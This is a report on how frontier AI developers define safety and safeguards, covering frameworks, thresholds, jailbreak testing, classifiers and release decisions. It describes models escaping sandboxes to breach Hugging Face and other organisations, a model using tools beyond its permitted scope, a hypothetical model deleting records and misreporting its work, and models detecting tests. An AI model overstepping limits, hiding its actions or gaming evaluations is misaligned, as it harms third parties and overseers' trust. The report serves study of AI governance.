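# How AI companies' own definitions of "safe" and "safeguards" affect when models are released

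## How a frontier model reaches the public and who can stop it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and each decides largely for itself when a new model is safe enough to release. In practice, the developer writes the safety standard, runs most of the tests and announces the result. The US federal government tests some models before release, but under agreements that companies can legally decline.

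This arrangement raises two questions. Does a company's definition of "safe" affect when it releases a model, or does the planned release date affect the definition? And who defines "safe" when no law does? Understanding either question requires some idea of how a model gets from its first training run to a paying customer, and who can stop it along the way.

### Frameworks, cards, classifiers and jailbreaks

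Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy listing the risks the company tests for and the steps it will take when a model reaches them. The framework centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protection. The company that writes these rules also sells access to the model, much as a ski resort that sells lift passes also decides which avalanche readings will close its slopes.

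OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds of this kind, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A company can also revise its framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists a procedure for updating the policy among the features these documents share, along with conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

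Laws have begun to affect these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks.

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a model from causing harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add filters, monitoring, access limits and protection against theft. One of the filters is the misuse classifier, a separate program that screens requests to a model, or the model's answers, for dangerous use. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, a classifier can block the exchange even if the model would have answered. Like an email spam filter, it can also block legitimate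 messages by mistake.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For instance, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene from a novel so that the model helps with something it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak is "universal" if it works across many kinds of request.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the tests and safeguards. The card is similar to the leaflet in a box of tablets, which lists side effects and how often they occurred. Unlike the leaflet, which a medicines regulator approves, a system card is not approved by any American regulator.

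### From training to staff use

OpenAI's Astra models are a useful example because the company published a lot about their development during 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into three stages: research, which includes training and testing; internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

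Much of the trouble with Astra came during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That month, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company's leadership can therefore stop an entire training programme.

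Employees lower down can stop a single run. Under that month's procedures, automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run at once, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Another stop followed in September, when OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. A research model in training had used a configuration fault to gain limited internet access, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

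Testing overlaps with training. Evaluators measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, often with its safeguards lowered so that refusals don't hide its abilities, and compare the results with the thresholds. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends which safeguards a release requires. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for the product schedule, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

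Release schedules can also affect testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and no new security measures followed. The reporters saw emails, but part of their account comes from employees who did not want to be named. The exchange is evidence that a planned release date affected how carefully OpenAI ran its tests, but it does not show whether the date also affected what OpenAI meant by "safe".

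Months after those emails, tests of this kind put release decisions in the news. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, when the models used a flaw in a vendor's software to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for secret information to use in the test, according to Metz, in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI detected it on July 19 and disclosed it on July 21, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had attacked the real systems of three organisations. The cause was different. A faulty set-up involving an outside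 testing partner had left a route to the internet open, while the prompts told the models that none existed, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic therefore described this as closer to an operational failure, although in the worst case the model had recognised that its target was probably real and continued. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that by the end of September Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta one of its own.

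A stricter rule about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of it was for internal research only. Other internal deployments carry the same risk, since at that stage OpenAI's employees may connect a model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. A failure can therefore reach people who never chose to use the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

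The company also decides whether to stop a model's use. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew an experimental model from its staff after the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions. It had posted to public pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions allowed it to use only the chat program Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restored limited staff access, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

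External evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or check its safeguards, have only recently been able to observe these early stages at OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, the company signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will see unreleased models and training data and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's leverage comes from publicity, since a bad report could embarrass OpenAI into delaying a release.

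### What CAISI is

The American government's testers work in a small centre at the Commerce Department that has been renamed twice. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as a move away from regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, now lists it on its website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* called the centre "recently renamed" in late October 2026. The change presumably follows from a September 29 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super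 intelligence". Most documents from 2025 and 2026 use CAISI, and the centre's own page still lists an assessment under that abbreviation.

CAISI's work has changed less than its name. It evaluates models for abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's most dangerous abilities, but these tests cannot by themselves show whether the safeguards on the public version work.

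CAISI cannot stop a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in the summer of 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. The June 2026 executive order on testing before release kept participation voluntary. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The system cards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models include the Institute's findings but not CAISI's.

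### Limited and general release

In a limited release, a company gives access only to selected organisations. It can monitor how a small number of known customers use the model, and can withdraw access more easily than it could from millions of unknown users. Anthropic, worried by Mythos's hacking skills, first released the model this way, and OpenAI has also given some models to selected partners first.

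At this point the government has had more influence than CAISI's lack of authority would suggest. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of business customers and planned to approve their access case by case, according to a report in The Information summarised in Punto Informatico's *Codex usato dal 97,9% dei dipendenti di OpenAI*. It later allowed the wider release. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, although those controls exist for other purposes, and it did not need the company's consent. Transformer attributes that decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members in which CAISI played little part. An American company can therefore decline the official review, but officials may still be able to delay its model by other means.

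General release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. It is the last point at which a company can keep a model from the public simply by not acting. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at this point in late September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off: a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up too easily when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. A model could have the faults of conduct Jain named while staying below every threshold for hacking or biological weapons.

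## What companies mean by "safe"

As the case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, "safe" covers more than staying below a threshold. Companies apply the word to models with at least four different properties: the model lacks a dangerous ability, it has the ability but safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, its release adds little to existing risk, or it behaves as its users and developer intend. A model can have one of these properties without the others, so a company and a critic can disagree about whether it is safe and both be telling the truth.

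### The four properties

A model lacks a dangerous ability if it cannot give a skilled and persistent user meaningful help with a particular harm, even with its safeguards switched off. This is the most robust kind of safety because it holds even if someone jailbreaks or steals the model. However, it tends to disappear as models improve, and it is hard to prove. When a model fails a dangerous task in testing, the testers may just not have found the right prompt or given it the right tools.

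Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the running history of its safety policy that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, similar to the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its August finding on Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that the company could not rule out critical hacking skills.

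If a model does have the dangerous ability, its developer can still call it safe when the risk that remains with the safeguards working is acceptable. Judging that requires an estimate of the remaining risk and a limit to compare it with. No developer can reduce risk to exactly zero, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so somebody has to choose the limit. Aviation regulators say that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no comparable figure. This kind of safety also lasts only as long as the safeguards do. Someone who finds a jailbreak, or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), can use the dangerous ability.

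Marginal risk is the risk to the world with a model released minus the risk without it. A model is safe on this measure when the difference is small, however large the risk without it already is. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk after accounting for the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

R₀ depends on competitors, so a model can suddenly become "safer" because a rival has released something dangerous. If every company compares its model with the latest one on the market, each may find only a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps rising. Ten releases that each raise the risk by a tenth will multiply it by about 2.6. A developer can avoid this by fixing the point of comparison. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with a world that has only the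 best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021.

A model behaves as intended if it does what its users and developer want, stays within the limits they set and reports honestly on what it did. Researchers usually call this alignment. It concerns what a model tends to do, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it could do. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment and did worse on it than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Users and developers can also want different things, as when a model follows a user's request for help making nerve gas even though its developer forbids it.

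### One model, four verdicts

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron that, without safeguards, can guide someone with an undergraduate degree in biology through growing a dangerous virus. The company adds a misuse classifier, which stops all but ten of the 1,000 people who would seek this help in a year. Whether the residual risk is acceptable depends on the company's limit. Given the same test results, a company that tolerated 20 such people getting through would release Heron, and a company that tolerated five would not.

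Now suppose someone released a free model with the same ability and no classifier on the internet six months ago. The ten people could have used that model, so Heron's release adds almost no risk. Its developer could call Heron safe on grounds of marginal risk even if it had no classifier. If the free model had never existed, all ten people would count against Heron, even though Heron itself would be the same.

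Meanwhile, an accountant asks Heron to tidy up a payroll program. Heron deletes records it had no permission to touch and reports that it left them alone. For the accountant, Heron is unsafe, and a better virus classifier would not help. It is also common for an older, weaker model to be unable to help anyone make a weapon, even though it might often misreport its work.

### What the frameworks cover

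The companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with disasters, but they differ on how large a disaster has to be to count. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's law on frontier AI sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the law but might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

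Companies also differ on which abilities matter. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to give Mythos a limited release. OpenAI tracks hacking as well as biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement.

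Persuasion shows how much the choice of risks can matter. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. So an extremely persuasive model could cross a threshold at Google that has no counterpart in OpenAI's main framework.

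Anthropic requires protections it calls ASL-3 for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft. OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

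Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April, uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) said the process that follows includes explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The company made an exception for misalignment. The 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* described the misalignment levels as exploratory. It included a way to detect when a model might be able to undermine human control, but no explicit criteria for accepting that risk.

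METR's comparison of twelve AI safety policies includes Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Meta's 2025 document covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. At its highest risk level, Meta stops development because the model would make possible a catastrophic scenario that other means would not, and safeguards cannot prevent this. A model that only matches existing tools does not reach that level, so the test counts only marginal risk. xAI's 2025 document is unusual in setting numerical limits on a model's conduct. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests from a restricted set and lie in fewer than half the cases in an honesty test. Meta and xAI may have revised these documents since.

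| Company and document | Risks covered | One threshold | What follows | Kind of safety it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Acceptable residual risk; intended behaviour for sabotage; marginal risk in some cases |
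| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | High: the model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Acceptable residual risk; marginal risk if a rival has released a similar model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | The model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" (wording of version 3.0) | Further protection and a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | Acceptable residual risk |
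| Meta, 2025 | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | The model alone makes a catastrophic scenario possible, and safeguards cannot prevent it | Meta stops development | Marginal risk, then acceptable residual risk |
| xAI, 2025 | Misuse for weapons or hacking; loss of control | The model answers one in 20 restricted requests, or lies in half the cases of an honesty test | No deployment until the model is under the limit | Acceptable residual risk; intended behaviour |

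For models below its thresholds, every framework also relies on their lack of ability and requires no extra protection. A single argument may draw on several properties. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage is low because its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and its protections would probably stop much of the harm if it were wrong. The overall verdict of low risk can still hold if one of these claims fails, but it is harder for a reader to tell which claim the verdict depends on most.

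Anthropic and OpenAI both give marginal risk more weight than they used to. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and declined to promise the latter unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI had already allowed for a similar argument in 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one.

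Anthropic kept some checks on this reasoning. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment and what it did to warn the public.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change what it means by "safe". Much of the current document dates from 2023, and the company's models are now approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a move toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control. The aviation and nuclear industries already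 use them. OpenAI called them an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify them. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. It found lists of required controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue.

### If-then commitments

The thresholds come from the idea of an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises that if a model can do X, protection Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model if Y is not ready. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the protection each required, and committed Anthropic to pausing if the protection was not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI followed that December with its first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) described as a "living document". Google DeepMind published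 its own policy in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. In one of his examples, a developer whose model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get that help. Because the promise is conditional, people can agree on it while disagreeing about when, or whether, such a model will arrive, and those who think the danger is remote give up very little by signing.

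Karnofsky knew that the tests and protections were immature, but he thought companies should publish their commitments anyway and improve them through use, since models might acquire the dangerous abilities before anyone had finished a proper standard. A company can revise a voluntary policy in weeks, whereas a legislature may be stuck with a bad legal threshold for years. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company, but his argument does not depend on his being impartial.

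Some of what he hoped for has happened. GovAI says these frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A written rule also lets a company discover that it has broken the rule, which is harder with only a general promise to be careful. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

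The same episode shows a weakness in the argument. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval between tests to six months and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Both changes had reasonable grounds, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But a company that revises its own rules as it learns may conclude that they were too strict, and it has a commercial reason to believe this. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Karnofsky's case for revision is strongest when someone outside the company can judge whether a change improves the policy or is merely convenient for the company.

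### "Significantly" and "acceptable"

Critics object that the frameworks leave their most important words undefined. A biology graduate might need nine months to make a pathogen with a model's help, instead of a year without it. Biologists could reasonably disagree about whether the model had helped "significantly", and the company's answer determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company also decides whether its safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

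AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the first, but found that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked. It concluded that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed Google's stronger security requirements but noted that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic more or less concedes the point, writing that its approach leaves flexibility in how a developer evaluates thresholds and argues for safety, and that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

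The usual defence of imprecise definitions is that precise rules go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. This is a fair reason not to fix a test in a policy, but a weaker reason to leave out how much risk the company would accept, since that need not change whenever a better test is developed.

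A numerical limit would not be enough to define "safe" either. xAI's limit of one answer in 20 can be less strict than it sounds, because a user can rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. How strict the limit is also depends on which requests xAI puts in the test.

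Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test of how useful a numerical threshold can be, because the company recently had to apply it. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

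"Double" here means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. A company progressing at double speed would make two such gains in one year, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has had to clarify even this definition twice. In April 2026 it said that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its staff. In July it considered a case in which AI sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

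Anthropic reported in August that, by its measurement, progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. On the ninefold baseline, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. "Less than a factor of two" was therefore accurate, but METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

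On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner points out that it is sensible to count forecasts, since by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already over. But a forecast leaves the company even more room for judgement than a measurement does, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

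## What counts as a safeguard and when it is judged sufficient

When a model crosses a threshold, the company must also decide which protections count as safeguards and whether they work well enough to release the model. The word "safeguard" covers measures that have little in common and fail in different ways.

### What safeguards act on

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and stay within its instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get past a model's defences, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the refusal rate on the most severe biological requests rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. The test exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the prompts came from attacks on earlier models. However, half of them came from an attacking program that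 OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attacks.

Training can also make a model less likely to cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting shortcut through systems the model was supposed to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of failures in such tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere. The results are also harder to rely on because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting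 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Misuse classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns hacking, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower and more capable model checks the answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's internal activity as it writes, and these can pause an answer mid-sentence. When the classifiers for Anthropic's Fable block a question, an older model answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology).

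A classifier evaluates only the input it receives, so it can miss a harmful project made up of many requests that each look ordinary. OpenAI includes this among the threats it plans for.

Identity checks help when the same request could come from an attacker or a defender. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards on hacking and biology, and organisations have to apply for full access to it. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak Blue for people who defend computer systems. On tasks that asked it to show a security flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. An identity check can't stop a vetted user from misusing the model or someone else from taking over their account, so OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

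After release, companies also monitor users' activity over time for signs of misuse, which can reveal patterns that no single request would, and they can restrict or ban accounts. With Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to the model's own behavior. A separate system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if the agent seems to be exceeding its instructions. Because the system runs alongside the agent, damage can occur before it intervenes. For some software connections, it can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

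Finally, companies protect the model's weights with encryption, access controls and restrictions on network traffic. Google DeepMind lists such security measures separately from those it applies when deploying a model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, identity checks and monitoring, and could alter it to weaken its refusals.

Even if a company guards a model's files, someone can still train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A model's private reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers in an internal test recovered this reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which had updated safeguards, 0.2% of the time. Distillation is still possible because a model can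 also learn from ordinary, harmless answers, which a company can't hide from its customers.

### Several safeguards at once

Companies combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose refusal training misses 2% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 1%. If the two fail independently, both will miss one request in 5,000 (0.02 × 0.01). If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusal training, both will miss one in 100, which is 50 times as many. OpenAI trains its refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

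A perfect result for the whole system can also hide a failure in one part of it. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. One of its tests asks for help getting dangerous genetic sequences past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. With all safeguards on, the model refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused 100% under the same conditions, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

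An evaluator who tested only the finished product would have given it a perfect score even though one of its two main defences was almost absent. The weakness mattered because someone might jailbreak the classifiers and because OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users. OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request even without classifiers, and released the model on November 17.

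### Hours without a universal jailbreak

A common way to judge safeguards is to have skilled people or programs attack them and to record how long the attackers go without finding a universal jailbreak. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Even if a long search finds no way around a safeguard, attackers may still find some. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours (an invented figure) and find nothing. If discoveries happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in that time is e^(−3000r). This is about 5% when r is one in 1,000, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out only rates higher than that. Attackers who are as good as the testers and spend 10,000 hours in total might still find ten.

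Outside attackers may be less skilled or less well informed than OpenAI's own testers, who could often see the model's private reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards. Outsiders can't see either, but there are more of them and they have no deadline.

One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing for Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing time on a standard AI chip. That figure covers only the model under attack, not the programs attacking it. The testing found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to obtain forbidden help while leaving the model competent enough to provide it.

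That requirement is sensible, since an attack that ruins the model's hacking skills is of little use to a hacker. But it means that a finding of "no jailbreak" only rules out jailbreaks of a certain severity. Anthropic likewise reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Companies may rate the same attack differently, and OpenAI said it was working with others in the industry on a common scale.

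### Blocking the dangerous and the harmless

Safeguards can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. A company that reported only the first kind of failure could get a perfect score by having its model refuse everything. OpenAI and SecureBio measured both kinds for biology:

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
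| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: requests that ought to be refused, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

On both tests Astra stopped more dangerous requests but also refused more harmless ones. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on OpenAI's test and from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's.

SecureBio's figures for dangerous requests are much lower than OpenAI's, even though SecureBio tested Astra with additional safeguards and OpenAI's figures are for the model alone. The two organisations used different questions and had different views of which ones a model should refuse. SecureBio also noted, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in how risky they are. The share of dangerous requests blocked therefore depends on who decides what is dangerous, and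 neither organisation's figures can be applied to the ordinary requests a model receives.

Because dangerous requests are rare, wrongly blocking harmless ones is a bigger problem than a low error rate makes it seem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and misses one, but it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

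The company can adjust how readily the classifier flags content. The table below also uses invented numbers, and its middle row shows the classifier just described.

| Setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous missed per million | Harmless blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | About 10,000 |
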